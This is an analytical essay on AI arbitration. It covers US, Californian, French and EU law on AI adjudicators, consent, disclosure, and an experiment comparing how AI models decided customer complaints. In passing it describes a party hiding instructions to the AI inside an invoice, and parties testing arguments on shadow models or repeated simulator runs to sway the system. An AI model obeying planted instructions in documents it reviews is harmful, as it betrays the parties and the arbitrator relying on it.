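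Caputo would require agencies to keep a dossier on each system, covering its data, test results, known weaknesses, changes and the people responsible for it. An update that materially changed outcomes or reasoning would require notice and an explanation. Courts would presume the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the system had passed a proper audit, but a claimant could still win by proving a specific flaw. If auditors eventually learn to verify what a system is doing by examining its internal workings, agencies could drop some of the procedures that now substitute for checking the decision itself. Caputo would keep others, because people should have a chance to take part in decisions that affect them.

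Caputo also says it would count against the proposal if auditing costs rose as fast as the complexity of the systems, because the dossier would then only add paperwork. Nobody has yet run the scheme at the scale needed to find out whether they would.

Arbitration lacks several of the conditions that would make an AI's errors easy to correct. Awards are generally confidential, appeals are rare, and annulling an award does not give a court the power to make the provider fix its software. An institution such as the AAA could commission independent audits and publish the results. Until someone does, the possibility of easy correction is a poor reason to drop checks on individual cases.

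Decisions already made are harder to correct. Caputo would sometimes let a faulty benefits system's decisions stand while the agency fixes the fault, accepting that reopening them all could overwhelm the agency. The agency can at least pay arrears afterwards. If an audit showed that the AI Arbitrator had misread handover emails in 100 final awards, the AAA could fix the software for later cases, but the 100 owners would have no ordinary way to recover their money.

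### Discretion and responsibility

Some critics think that judging a decision only by its accuracy, as the discussion has so far, leaves out much of what a judge does. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) examine whether judges should ask language models for the ordinary meaning of legal words. Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, proposed this in a case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Supporters hope that a model trained on vast amounts of everyday language will be more objective than a judge's intuition.

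Pruss and Allen reply that someone must still choose which context matters, and that choice can settle the case. A ban on vehicles in a park may cover a pushchair if the judge goes by a dictionary, but probably not if the judge considers what harm the ban is meant to prevent. If all judges used one model and one prompt, their answers might become more consistent, but part of their discretion would pass to the engineers who built the model. Pruss and Allen grant, for the sake of argument, that a model could predict public opinion very well. Its predictions would still only reflect what most people think, including their prejudices, whereas the court's task is to determine what the law is.

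The same gap could appear in the invoice dispute. A model might correctly predict that 80 of 100 builders would read the handover email as acceptance of the floor. Someone would still have to decide whether it is reasonable to hold a shopkeeper to the builders' reading.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to AI judges even if they can accurately predict what a good human judge would decide. The prediction would come from correlations in legal texts, such as patterns of syntax, which Ebrahimi Afrouzi considers the wrong basis for a judgment however often it matches the right result. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) distinguishes a problem that testing might solve from one that it might not. Experiments offered in support of AI legal interpretation gave brittle and often arbitrary results, which better models might remedy. The experiments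 also may not measure legal interpretation at all, and more consistent answers would not settle whether they do.

These criticisms are strongest in public courts, where judges exercise power over people who never agreed to it. A US appeals judge quoted by Horton joked that the parties to an arbitration can choose almost any procedure short of trial by battle. If the contractor and the owner both understand that a model will predict what a typical arbitrator would decide, and prefer that to paying for an arbitrator's own judgment, the arrangement seems to wrong no one. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection in particular seems too strong for a dispute of this size. It is stronger when one side wrote the arbitration clause and the other had little choice but to sign.

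Posner would keep a human for close calls, where the law could support either result: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". A track record is little help in such cases because there is no agreed answer to score the system against. Several hundred checked awards might justify leaving the arithmetic of the refit invoice to the AI, but they would not show who ought to decide whether a slightly uneven floor is good enough.

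## Whether the law lets an AI system decide, and with whose consent

Suppose the contractor and the owner agree in writing that an AI system alone will decide their dispute, and the system orders the owner to pay $34,000. Courts have little reason to get involved if the owner pays. But if the owner refuses, the contractor needs a court to enforce the decision, and US lawyers disagree about whether a court could treat the system's output as an arbitration award.

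Whether the result counts as an award affects how the winner can enforce it. Under section 9 of the Federal Arbitration Act, if the parties agreed that a court could enter judgment on the award, the winner has a year to ask the court to confirm it, and the court must do so unless one of the Act's few exceptions applies. Without an award, the contractor would have to sue on the owner's written promise to accept the result, as on any other contract, and the owner could raise any defence that contract law allows. Evans compares the arrangement to an agreement to flip a coin, which can bind the people who made it without being arbitration.

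### The case for AI arbitrators under the Federal Arbitration Act

Broyde and Mei (2024), in *Don't Kill the Baby!*, argue that the Federal Arbitration Act already protects an agreement to have an AI system arbitrate. Section 2 makes agreements to arbitrate "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable", and sections 3 and 4 require courts to pause a lawsuit and send the parties to arbitration on the terms they chose. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court said the Act's main purpose is to ensure that arbitration agreements are enforced according to their terms. Broyde and Mei conclude that courts should also enforce terms that name an AI system.

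They also point out that courts already let parties choose their procedures, including decisions on documents alone and hearings by video. They quote the rest of the joke about trial by battle, which Richard Posner, Eric Posner's father, made when he was a federal appeals judge. The joke also rules out a decision, "more doubtfully, by a panel of three monkeys". That leaves some room for non-human decision-makers, but Posner was writing about a case decided by human arbitrators, so the joke doesn't settle whether the law lets an AI system decide.

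*Stranger Disputes* (Szalai, 2025) relies on the Act's history and purpose as well as its text. The merchant groups behind the Act wanted quick commercial decisions outside the courts, and Congress never defined arbitration. Szalai infers that the Act is flexible enough to cover an AI arbitrator, and that both a clause signed before any dispute and the resulting award should bind the parties. Szalai still considers AI arbitrators inappropriate for consumer and workplace disputes.

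Both arguments depend on AI decision-making counting as arbitration. Section 2 covers agreements to settle a dispute "by arbitration", so a court has to decide what arbitration is before it can enforce the terms. *Concepcion* does not help with that, because nobody in the case doubted that the arbitrator would be human.

### The case that an arbitrator must be human

Evans asks what "arbitrator" meant when Congress passed the Act in 1925, and cites legal and general dictionaries from 1910 to 1914. *Black's Law Dictionary* defined an arbitrator as "a private, disinterested person", and *Webster's* also used the word "person". The choice of 1925 has good support, because the Supreme Court gave the Act's words their ordinary 1925 meaning in *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019).

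The rest of the Act fits this reading. Section 7 lets arbitrators summon witnesses to "attend before them" and requires them to sign the summons. Section 10 allows a court to vacate an award for "evident partiality or corruption in the arbitrators", or if they were "guilty of misconduct". Section 9 does not say that arbitrators must sign the award, although Evans finds that requirement there. Letters Blogatory's *The Robot Arbitrator Can't Issue Confirmable Awards*, by a lawyer who began working on the argument with Evans, correctly places the signature rule in section 7.

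A supporter of AI arbitrators could point out that federal law often counts companies as "persons". Evans answers that a company can arbitrate only through the people who act for it, whereas an AI system would decide without people acting for it.

Evans adds that current AI only simulates judgment and has no real understanding or moral responsibility. This makes the argument more vulnerable than it needs to be, because it invites a debate about what AI can do, which changes every few months. Letters Blogatory avoids that debate by arguing that Congress must have had people in mind, because the 1925 Act protects parties against human weaknesses in arbitrators, such as taking bribes or favouring a friend. A court could accept that an AI system reasons better than any arbitrator and still hold that the Act does not cover it.

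Broyde and Mei argue that an AI arbitrator cannot commit the misconduct listed in section 10, so using one preserves the integrity of the process. Evans draws the opposite conclusion from nearly the same premise, arguing that if a machine cannot commit misconduct, section 10 gives the losing party no remedy for the machine's biases and invented citations, and that Congress cannot have intended such a gap.

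Evans, like Broyde and Mei, probably overstates how badly section 10 fits a machine. The section counts refusing to hear relevant evidence as misconduct. If the system never processes the owner's photographs of the floor, a court could reasonably find that the owner did not get a hearing on them, regardless of the system's intent. Section 10 also covers awards obtained by fraud, which could include an award to a contractor who hid instructions to the AI in the invoice. The gap in section 10 is therefore smaller than Evans suggests, and an AI arbitrator's award is less safe from challenge than Broyde and Mei suggest. The wording still favours Evans on the narrower point of what Congress meant by an arbitrator.

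Two further arguments in Evans's article are weaker. The first relies on the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims very large powers. Evans acknowledges that the doctrine has traditionally constrained agencies, and private parties who choose an AI arbitrator are not an agency. The second relies on *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider an algorithm's risk scores in sentencing, provided the judge kept the final decision and received written warnings about the scores. That case concerned a criminal defendant who had not agreed to the algorithm, and constitutional due process generally does not apply to private arbitration.

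Evans has the better textual case against awards made by AI alone, but it is harder to predict what courts will do. Evans and Letters Blogatory both cite *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), in which the Supreme Court held that parties cannot add to the Act's grounds for reviewing an award. If parties cannot change those grounds by contract, they presumably cannot redefine "arbitrator" either. But Letters Blogatory concedes that courts sometimes give party choice too much weight in order to promote arbitration, and is reluctant to predict that the argument would win.

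Evans and Letters Blogatory both think an award drafted by AI and issued by a human arbitrator is probably enforceable. Evans requires the arbitrator to have the evidence, the expertise and enough time to assess the draft, to be free to reject it, and to take personal responsibility for the result. Evans considers the AAA's AI Arbitrator permissible. That seems right for the procedure as written, but an arbitrator who signed the shop award without opening the handover email would fail Evans's test.

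### What courts have decided so far

No US court is known to have ruled on an award made by AI alone. In the closest case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer who lost before a human arbitrator alleged that the award was written partly with AI. According to the Israeli business newspaper Globes, the arbitrator held ten days of hearings in December 2024, said that the award should be out before a trip, and issued it on the day of departure.

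In a petition quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the customer argued that the contract gave the decision to "a neutral arbitrator" and that the parties expected a human. The customer also cited ChatGPT's opinion that a paragraph looked machine-written, which is weak evidence because people also write awkward and repetitive paragraphs. The court did not weigh the argument or the evidence. It dismissed the petition in December 2025 because the case raised no question of federal law and fell short of the $75,000 that federal courts require in disputes between citizens of different states, Bloomberg Government reported.

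The shop dispute would fail the same test. AI arbitration is starting with small claims, so state courts may well be the first to decide whether an AI-only award counts, and they could disagree for years.

### California's ban on delegation

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It provides that an arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their decision-making process" to a generative AI tool, according to Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026).

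An earlier draft of the bill would have banned giving AI any task that could influence a decision, according to *SB 574* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That ban could have covered even a chronology of the shop refit. The AAA opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and the enacted section no longer contains the ban. In *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale still considers the boundary between assistance and delegation unresolved.

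The AI Arbitrator falls close to that boundary. Under its rules, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the system, which a court could easily see as part of the decision-making process. The AAA can argue that the human arbitrator delegates nothing, because the arbitrator must still reach a decision after reading the draft. It does not need to make that argument yet, because its platform does not offer binding arbitration in California. Other arbitrators in the state who ask a language model for a complete draft will face the question of delegation in January.

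Under California's SB 574, two companies that both prefer a cheap AI draft might be unable to authorise one. Mondaq's *California SB 574 Would Bar Attorneys From Delegating The Practice Of Law* summarises the new section and mentions a savings clause that preserves the arbitrator's duties of neutrality, competence and diligence, but it mentions no exception for parties who want the AI to do more.

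Those companies could argue that federal law overrides the ban. Broyde and Mei cite *Perry v. Thomas* (1987), in which the Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act displaced a California law keeping wage claims out of arbitration. By January 2026, a California Senate analysis had questioned the bill's limits on arbitrators, according to Daily Journal's *California tests its authority to regulate AI use in arbitration* (2026). David Horton told Bloomberg Government that a categorical state ban on AI risks being overridden too, unless the Supreme Court rules that the Act itself prohibits automation.

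Horton (2024) reads the Federal Arbitration Act as applying only to adjudication by a "person". On that reading, federal law leaves each state to choose whether its courts enforce agreements to let an AI alone decide a dispute. If Horton is right, California could safely ban decisions made by AI alone, but would be on weaker ground in restricting a human arbitrator who uses AI with the parties' consent, because the Act plainly covers that arbitrator's awards.

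A state that wanted to enforce AI-only awards would probably have to pass a new law too. More than twenty states have adopted the Revised Uniform Arbitration Act, which defines an arbitrator as "an individual". That term is harder to read as including software than any wording in the federal Act.

### Countries that require a human arbitrator

Article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person with full legal capacity to act as arbitrator. If the contractor and the owner were both in Lyon and their contract named an AI system, the system could not validly decide the case. But this express ban on non-human arbitrators applies only to domestic arbitration. Evans notes that in international cases French law even lets parties appoint a legal entity. French courts might still reject software, which is neither a natural person nor a legal entity.

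Evans lists Portugal and the Netherlands as also requiring a natural person, and cites a survey of 11 jurisdictions in which no statute clearly provides for a robot arbitrator. Evans goes too far in treating this as an international consensus, because a statute that does not mention robots may leave the question open. The French and Portuguese examples show that legislatures can require a human arbitrator, but the lack of such a requirement in the US statute is weak evidence that it allows machines, because Congress had no reason to exclude them in 1925.

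Requiring a natural person also does little to specify what that person must do. An arbitrator in Lyon who signs an AI draft without reading it still meets the requirement. Preventing this takes a rule against delegation, such as California's, or some way of checking the arbitrator's work.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union mainly regulates the AI systems themselves. Annex III of its 2024 AI Act lists high-risk uses. Point 8 covers systems meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, or systems used similarly in alternative dispute resolution. A system that drafts a binding award in a workplace dispute would almost certainly count as high-risk. A tool that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task may not, under an exception in Article 6.

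High-risk systems are allowed but subject to duties. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An explanatory recital adds that the final decision should remain a human one, but a recital only guides interpretation. Article 14 makes it possible for a human reviewer to reject a bad draft, but it does not guarantee that the reviewer will read the draft closely enough to notice its faults.

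Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the Annex III duties would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. An arbitral institution planning to use such a system in Europe should use the date in the Act as amended.

### Rules for judges

Public courts have mostly adopted the principle that AI may help but a judge must decide. The Canadian Judicial Council bars judges from delegating their decisions, including to a computer program. The Israeli courts published an ethics code in March 2026, before the planned introduction of a judges' system built on Google's Gemini. According to Globes, the code treats AI as an auxiliary tool and requires human supervision and responsibility.

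India's Supreme Court has gone into the most detail. Its 57 draft regulations, published on 3 June 2026, require AI to stay "strictly subservient to human judgment" and make only the human decision-maker accountable, as Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* explains. A month later the court condemned two company law tribunals for relying on material that AI had fabricated. Both tribunals had human members throughout, so keeping a person formally in charge did not prevent the error.

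Kluwer Arbitration Blog advises against copying the Indian draft into arbitration. Unlike a court, which is one public institution, an arbitration involves lawyers, arbitrators and an administering body, each with different duties and reasons for using AI. A rule that judges must decide protects defendants who never consented to the court's authority, but in arbitration it could stop two willing parties from getting the procedure they want. How much weight their wishes deserve depends on what they agreed to and when.

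### What consent needs to cover

Agreeing to "the use of AI" in an arbitration says little about what a party has accepted, because the phrase covers both preparing a timeline and making the final decision. Arbitration users distinguish between these tasks. Kluwer Arbitration Blog reports that in a 2025 survey by Queen Mary University of London and the law firm White & Case, 77% of respondents were comfortable with AI helping to calculate damages, and 66% supported its use for summarising submissions. Neither figure shows support for letting AI decide a case.

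A useful consent form would therefore describe the AI's part plainly. For the shop dispute, it could read: "An AI system will write a complete draft of the decision. A human arbitrator will read your documents, can change anything in the draft and is responsible for the result." If no human will read the documents, the form should say so just as plainly. Evans similarly proposes that any future law on AI arbitration require the parties to agree specifically to adjudication by a computer program.

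The parties also need to be able to refuse an AI decision, and the alternative has to be affordable. The AAA sends a case to its ordinary process if either side declines to opt in. Suppose another provider charged a customer $100 for an AI decision and $1,500 for a human one. A customer with a $900 claim could refuse the AI only by paying more than the claim is worth. In a consumer case, the company that chose the provider could pay the difference. The provider should also not tell the arbitrator about the refusal, because the arbitrator might wonder why the customer feared an AI decision.

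Changes to the system are harder to handle. A contract signed in 2026 may produce its first dispute in 2029, and many arbitration clauses adopt an institution's rules as they stand when someone files a claim. This works well enough for a new deadline or fee. But if the institution had stopped using human reviewers by then, the owner would get a decision no human had reviewed, despite having agreed to a human-reviewed draft.

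Requiring new consent for every software update would be unworkable, and a party that was losing could block the repair of a fault. A reasonable rule would require new consent if the AI takes on a larger role or the institution removes a safeguard. If a new model does the same job, notice before the first submission and a chance to withdraw should be enough. Once submissions begin, the institution should keep the system fixed except for repairs, and tell both sides about any repair that could affect their case.

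The simplest problem is that an older clause sending disputes to "an arbitrator", such as one from 2015, almost certainly meant a person, as the petitioner in *LaPaglia* argued. The National Law Review suggests that lawyers drafting new contracts consider whether to address AI expressly. An express term will make consent clearer in contracts that both sides negotiate, but it may not help when one side writes the contract, because the other side may not read it.

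### Agreement after a dispute and clauses in standard contracts

People can make a better choice once they know what the dispute is about. On the day of signing, the owner could only have guessed. After the refit, the owner knows that the case depends on an email and some photographs, that about $6,000 is in doubt, and that no witness needs to testify. The owner can then ask a lawyer whether an AI draft suits such a case.

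One side often benefits from refusing consent. If the owner expects to lose $34,000 and pays 8% a year on a business loan, delaying payment by six months saves $1,360 in interest, unless the award adds interest. A clause signed in advance avoids this problem because neither side yet knows who will want to delay. For two businesses that can both negotiate, an advance clause that states the AI's role and deals with later changes seems good enough.

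In consumer and employment contracts, one side writes the arbitration clause and the other has to accept it to get the product or the job. In *Concepcion*, customers sued AT&T for charging them about $30 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. Their contract ruled out class actions, and the Supreme Court enforced that term even though California's courts considered many such terms unfair. If AI decision-making counts as arbitration, a phone company could use the same reasoning to impose it on millions of customers. A court could still strike out a clause on grounds that apply to any contract, such as fraud, but *Concepcion* limits how far a state can use general fairness rules against the basic features of arbitration.

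How courts read the Federal Arbitration Act therefore also determines who could protect these customers. If Broyde and Mei or Szalai are right, Congress holds most of that power. On Horton's reading, each state could require a human arbitrator or set conditions for using AI. On Evans's reading, a company could not get an AI-only award confirmed under the Act until Congress changed it.

Evans's reading would help customers who are pursued for a debt more than customers who claim a refund. A company that wants to collect a debt needs a court to enforce the decision, so the customer can wait and object there. But if an AI system rejects a customer's claim for a $30 refund, the company already has the money and needs no court. The customer could argue that the decision was not an arbitral award and sue, but hardly anyone would do that for $30.

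Writers on both sides of the statutory debate would treat ordinary consumers separately. Szalai thinks the Act allows AI arbitrators but would not use them for consumers or workers. Evans would not count a standard-form clause as consent to AI adjudication, and suggests that Congress might reserve employment discrimination and civil rights claims for humans. Letters Blogatory accepts human-reviewed AI drafts in repetitive, document-heavy cases but opposes them in consumer arbitration. According to Bloomberg Government, the AAA expects its tool to be used in consumer and employment cases eventually.

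Banning AI from all such cases could leave customers with no practical way to resolve a $30 dispute, which may be worth pursuing only if the decision is quick and nearly free. One compromise is to bind only the company in advance. Its standard contract would let the customer choose between an AI and a human after a dispute arises, and the company would have to accept the AI if the customer chose it. The company could not refuse in order to cause delay, and the customer would know the facts of the dispute before choosing. Companies would object that customers could pick whichever process seemed more generous to them. That is a disadvantage, but today the company usually makes that choice when it writes the contract.

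## Disclosure of the system and objections to its independence

A customer choosing between an AI and a human arbitrator needs information about both. Arbitration rules have long required human arbitrators to disclose their ties to the parties, but few require an institution to disclose who built its AI adjudicator, what instructions the system follows, or whether anyone changed it during a case.

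### How disclosure works for human arbitrators

KCAB International (2026), the international centre of the Korean Commercial Arbitration Board, has fairly typical rules. Before taking a case, an arbitrator signs a statement of impartiality and independence and discloses anything likely to raise reasonable doubts about either. The parties receive the statement. If something new comes up, such as the arbitrator's law firm taking on one of the parties as a client, the arbitrator must immediately disclose it in writing.

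A party has 15 days from learning of the problem to challenge the arbitrator. The arbitrator and the other side can comment. If the other side opposes the challenge and the arbitrator does not resign, the institution's arbitration court decides. After a replacement, the new tribunal consults the parties on which steps to repeat.

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which runs one of the best-known arbitration systems, has gone further with its rules in force since 1 June 2026. Arbitrators who doubt whether they need to disclose something must now disclose it, according to CMS's *ICC Arbitration Rules 2026*. This makes sense because the arbitrator is often the only person who knows about a tie. If the arbitrator in the invoice dispute once did paid work for the contractor, the owner can hardly object without being told.

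The parties also need this information before the award because, according to Mondaq, several sets of American Arbitration Association (AAA) rules allow an arbitrator to be disqualified before an award but not after it. Under Rule R-12 of the AAA's AI Led Arbitration Rules, the parties agree not to call the human arbitrator or any AAA employee to testify in a related lawsuit, so an owner who lost and then began to suspect the model would have trouble getting evidence about it.

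### What an AI adjudicator's disclosure would contain

The AI Led Arbitration Rules place the duty of disclosure on the human arbitrator alone and contain no procedure for objecting to the AI. Rule R-1(b) lets the AAA or the human arbitrator deal with situations the Rules do not address, so either could consider an objection. But then the AAA or an arbitrator on its roster would be judging the AAA's own product.

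An equivalent disclosure for the AI would start with its developers, which for the AI Arbitrator include McKinsey and OpenAI. If the contractor were a large building company that McKinsey advised, the owner would reasonably want to know, even though McKinsey is unlikely to have tuned the system for one client. If OpenAI were a party, its model should not draft the award. An institution could check for such ties when a case arrives, as a law firm does before accepting a client.

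The parties would also need the model's name and exact version, because a developer can sell quite different versions under one product name. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) includes a template agreement under which parties must identify the AI tool they plan to use and its version. The tribunal must disclose its use of AI in advance, but the template does not expressly require it to name the version. It seems the tribunal should face the stricter requirement, because its tool is closer to the decision.

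Standing instructions are the text that an institution adds to the prompt in every case. An instruction that the claimant must prove the claim only restates ordinary law. But an instruction to treat taking possession of a shop as accepting the work would decide much of the invoice dispute before anyone filed anything. The sources the system can search can also influence the outcome in advance. If its legal collection includes cases on acceptance but omits a statute on hidden defects, the owner should be able to point that out.

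The origin of the training examples is harder to disclose because the old awards are confidential. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Er, Smiley and colleagues, 2025), the practitioner Daniel Guadalupe asks whether past awards might favour owners over contractors in home improvement disputes, where consumer fraud laws often apply. The AAA could help answer that by publishing how often each side won, without revealing any single award.

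Accounts of the training examples also differ. Albert Bates and Zachary Torres-Fowler, also quoted there, credit the American Arbitration Association (AAA) for being open about its model, data and testing, but they describe the training material as files from about 1,400 documents-only cases rather than 1,500 awards. Files would include evidence that the awards leave out. The AAA now also offers the system for commercial disputes, so a party arguing over a software licence would want to know whether the examples still come only from construction cases.

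A duty to update would require telling the parties about any change to the model, its instructions or the sources it can search during the case. Under Rule R-2(b), the version of the Rules in force at filing governs the whole case. The AAA has no similar rule fixing the version of the model, although a new model could affect the result more than a new deadline would.

### Choosing the model that decides

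In July 2026, three people from Kleros, an online dispute resolution platform, published an experiment on what happens when the AI model deciding a case changes. *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, describes the experiment, which used 99 customer complaints against Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, over problems such as unauthorised withdrawals and failed transfers. Randomly selected human jurors had already decided these cases through Kleros. The researchers gave each model the same instructions, process and decision rules that the jurors had used.

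| Model | Customer wins | Company wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 must have disagreed in at least 11 cases. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also disagreed in 11, and in ten of those Opus 4.8 ruled for the company where Opus 4.7 had ruled for the customer. In one, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card unused since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong sign of fraud. Opus 4.8 agreed that Lemon's defence was weak but ruled that the customer still had not proved the claim.

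The article does not report how often one version gives different decisions when it decides the same case twice, so some of the 11 changes may be random. But random changes should go in both directions about equally. If all 11 were random, a split of ten to one or worse would occur only about 1.2% of the time, so the shift towards the company is probably real.

The evidence covers only one company and one kind of dispute, so it is narrower than some of the article's conclusions. The claim that models can have "opposite leanings" goes too far, because all three mostly sided with Lemon. Opus 4.7 came closer than ChatGPT to the human jurors' results, but the jurors were not necessarily right, and Opus 4.8 may have applied the burden of proof more correctly. The authors also have an interest in the subject, since Kleros uses panels of jurors and they recommend panels of models. They have shared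 the data, so others can check the counts.

Even so, a company could profit from differences of this size. Suppose it faces 10,000 similar claims a year, averaging $60 each. At the rates in the experiment, it would lose about 1,410 of them before Opus 4.7 and about 300 before ChatGPT 5.5, a difference of roughly $67,000. The company could run its old disputes through each model and name the one that favored it more in its contracts. No human arbitrator would agree to decide 99 old cases before being appointed, and a customer with a single claim has no old disputes to run through the models.

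The article suggests letting parties challenge a model whose known disposition raises a reasonable suspicion of imbalance. Applied broadly, this rule would allow too many objections. The contractor could object to any model that reads acceptance emails narrowly, and the owner to any that reads them broadly. Challenges to human arbitrators mostly concern a tie to a party or prejudice against one, and general views about contract law are rarely enough. A similar limit would suit AI, allowing removal if the developer has ties to a party or if there is evidence that the system treats one kind of party worse in otherwise identical cases. General leanings are better handled when choosing the model.

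Replacing a model should be quicker than replacing a person, because another model can process the file within hours. The institution would also need to keep the first model's draft from the human reviewer, who might otherwise carry its conclusions over to the second draft.

### Four ways to take the choice away from the parties

A neutral institution could pick the model. This stops a company from naming its favourite, but the company can still choose the institution. If two institutions use different models, a phone company that files thousands of cases could choose the one whose model suits it. An institution should therefore publish its selection criteria and commit to them before it knows which companies will benefit.

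Fixing the model version for each case prevents a change partway through, but parties can still time their filing to get the version they prefer. A contractor who hears that next month's model is tougher on claimants can file this month. The institution could reduce this by not announcing update dates in advance. It would also need the developer to promise to keep the old version running until the last case under it ends.

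Random assignment among approved models removes most of the advantage of testing them. With an equal chance of ChatGPT 5.5 or Opus 4.7, Lemon's customers would have won about 8.6% of cases on average, whatever the company preferred. However, the draw would have decided the winner in at least 11 of the 99 cases. Human arbitration involves the same kind of luck, though parties may find it harder to accept when they can see the other model's answer. The draw should happen after filing, and neither side should be able to withdraw and file again to get a different model.

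The Kleros team prefers panels of several models, perhaps dozens, because models cost far less than arbitrators. Suppose three models each decide 10% of cases wrongly. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If they all fail in the same cases, the panel is still wrong 10% of the time, however many such models it includes.

The Lemon results show how a panel can just follow its majority. The two Claude versions agreed in siding with the customer in four cases, and ChatGPT sided with the customer in three cases in total. A majority vote of the three models would have given customers between four and seven wins, compared with 14 under Opus 4.7 alone. Two of the three models come from the same family, so a more varied panel might do better.

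Panels also lose independence if the models discuss the case before voting. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes ChatGPT, Claude and Grok deliberating together and unanimously acquitting a teenager of robbery. The judge in the real juvenile case behind the exercise had found the defendant guilty. One mock trial cannot show which verdict was right, but the three votes were not independent, because the models had read each other's arguments.

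For small disputes, the best approach is probably to publish a list of approved models, draw one at random after filing, and keep its version fixed until the award. A panel may be worth adding if tests show that its members make different mistakes.

### What institutions currently require

Most institutional texts on AI are advisory. They mainly address arbitrators who choose to use a tool, and fit less well when the institution supplies the system and assigns a human to review it. Besides Ciarb, the Vienna International Arbitral Centre (VIAC) issued guidance in 2025, and the SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm published its *Guide to the use of artificial intelligence* in 2024. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has issued its *AAAi Standards for AI in ADR*, and the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center published guidelines in 2024.

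| Text | Legal force | Duties on arbitrators | Duties on parties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KCAB International | Binding rules, but the AI clause only encourages | Encouraged to discuss AI use with the parties | No separate duty to disclose AI use |
| Ciarb | Advice unless an agreement or order adopts it | Encouraged to consult the parties; should not use a tool if they disagree | Arbitrators may order disclosure |
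| VIAC | Advice | May name the tool and its tasks; parties can then comment | Arbitrators may request disclosure of evidence made with AI |
| SCC Arbitration Institute | Advice | Encouraged to disclose AI use on facts and law | None |
| American Arbitration Association | Advice to arbitrators and lawyers | Should tell participants how AI informs their process | Lawyers should explain how they used AI |
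| Silicon Valley centre | Advice unless the parties adopt it | Should disclose before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record | No general duty; decided case by case |

Ciarb states that disclosure "may be required" where AI may affect the evidence or the outcome, and the arbitrators decide whether to order it. An overview on Mondaq describes disclosure in these situations as mandatory, which is stronger than Ciarb's wording. Once arbitrators order disclosure, the duty normally continues throughout the case. If a party breaches it, they can draw conclusions against that party or make it pay more of the costs. Parties generally need not disclose private use of AI that does not interfere with the proceedings.

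Ciarb is also inconsistent about what happens when a party objects to the arbitrator's own tool. Under Article 9, the arbitrator should not use it if the parties disagree. Under the longer template order, the tribunal gives notice of a high-risk use, the parties have 14 days to comment, and either can request a hearing. The tribunal may then proceed despite an objection if, within 14 days of the hearing, it explains in writing how it will reduce the risks. The American Arbitration Association's *2025 Future Dispute Resolution Conference Report* records that panellists favoured the stricter approach. They thought tribunals should disclose planned AI use at the outset and not use it if the parties object, while lawyers' disclosure should depend on the context.

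Vienna gives arbitrators the most freedom by letting them decide whether to disclose their own use of AI, so a party may never learn that there was anything to comment on. The SCC gives a better reason for disclosure, which is that it can protect the right to be heard and help keep the tribunal within its powers. But the SCC imposes no obligations, and Daily Jus' *Navigating AI Disclosure in Arbitration* (2025) notes that the SCC's guide does not cover disclosure by the parties.

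The Korean rules are stronger than the others, but mostly in provisions outside their AI clause. Under Article 16.4, the tribunal must take account of any reasoned objection that a technology would impair a party's ability to present its case. The owner could use this to oppose an AI summary tool that cannot process photographs. The rules on tribunal secretaries, who assist with administrative and procedural tasks, are stricter still. A tribunal can appoint a secretary only with the parties' consent, although silence can count as consent, and the secretary must make the same disclosures as an arbitrator. These conditions oddly apply to a person who arranges the timetable but not to an AI that drafts the award.

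The ICC's 2026 rules do not mention AI, though the ICC has set up a task force on it. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The New ICC Rules Are Not Silent About Their Own AI Silence* argues that existing articles already govern AI and that the provisions on tribunal secretaries supply the test. The analogy is good, but an express rule would save parties from arguing for it in each case.

None of this guidance gives a party a dependable way to remove an AI adjudicator. Similarly, Mondaq finds that the AAA's standards do not explain how a party would prove that an arbitrator misused AI or what remedy would follow.

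### Trade secrets and tailored submissions

Developers can fairly object to publishing everything, because a competitor could copy instructions and examples that may have taken years to refine. Publication would also help parties tailor their submissions to the system. If the contractor knew that the system gave extra weight to whatever appeared first in a submission, it would put the handover email first and leave the complaints about the floor until the end.

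Parties can learn much of this without any disclosure. Antoine Smiley and Eugenie Rogers, writing in Er and colleagues, expect parties to build "shadow" models that imitate the AI Arbitrator and to test arguments on them, which would favour whoever has the best tools. Cain, Spence and colleagues already advise lawyers to consider how AI tools will interpret and summarise their drafting. The American Arbitration Association has announced a Resolution Simulator that, according to its *AI Arbitration Explained*, runs on the AI Arbitrator and shows parties the strengths and weaknesses of their case. If the simulator allows repeated runs, a contractor could try ten versions of an argument and submit the most successful one.

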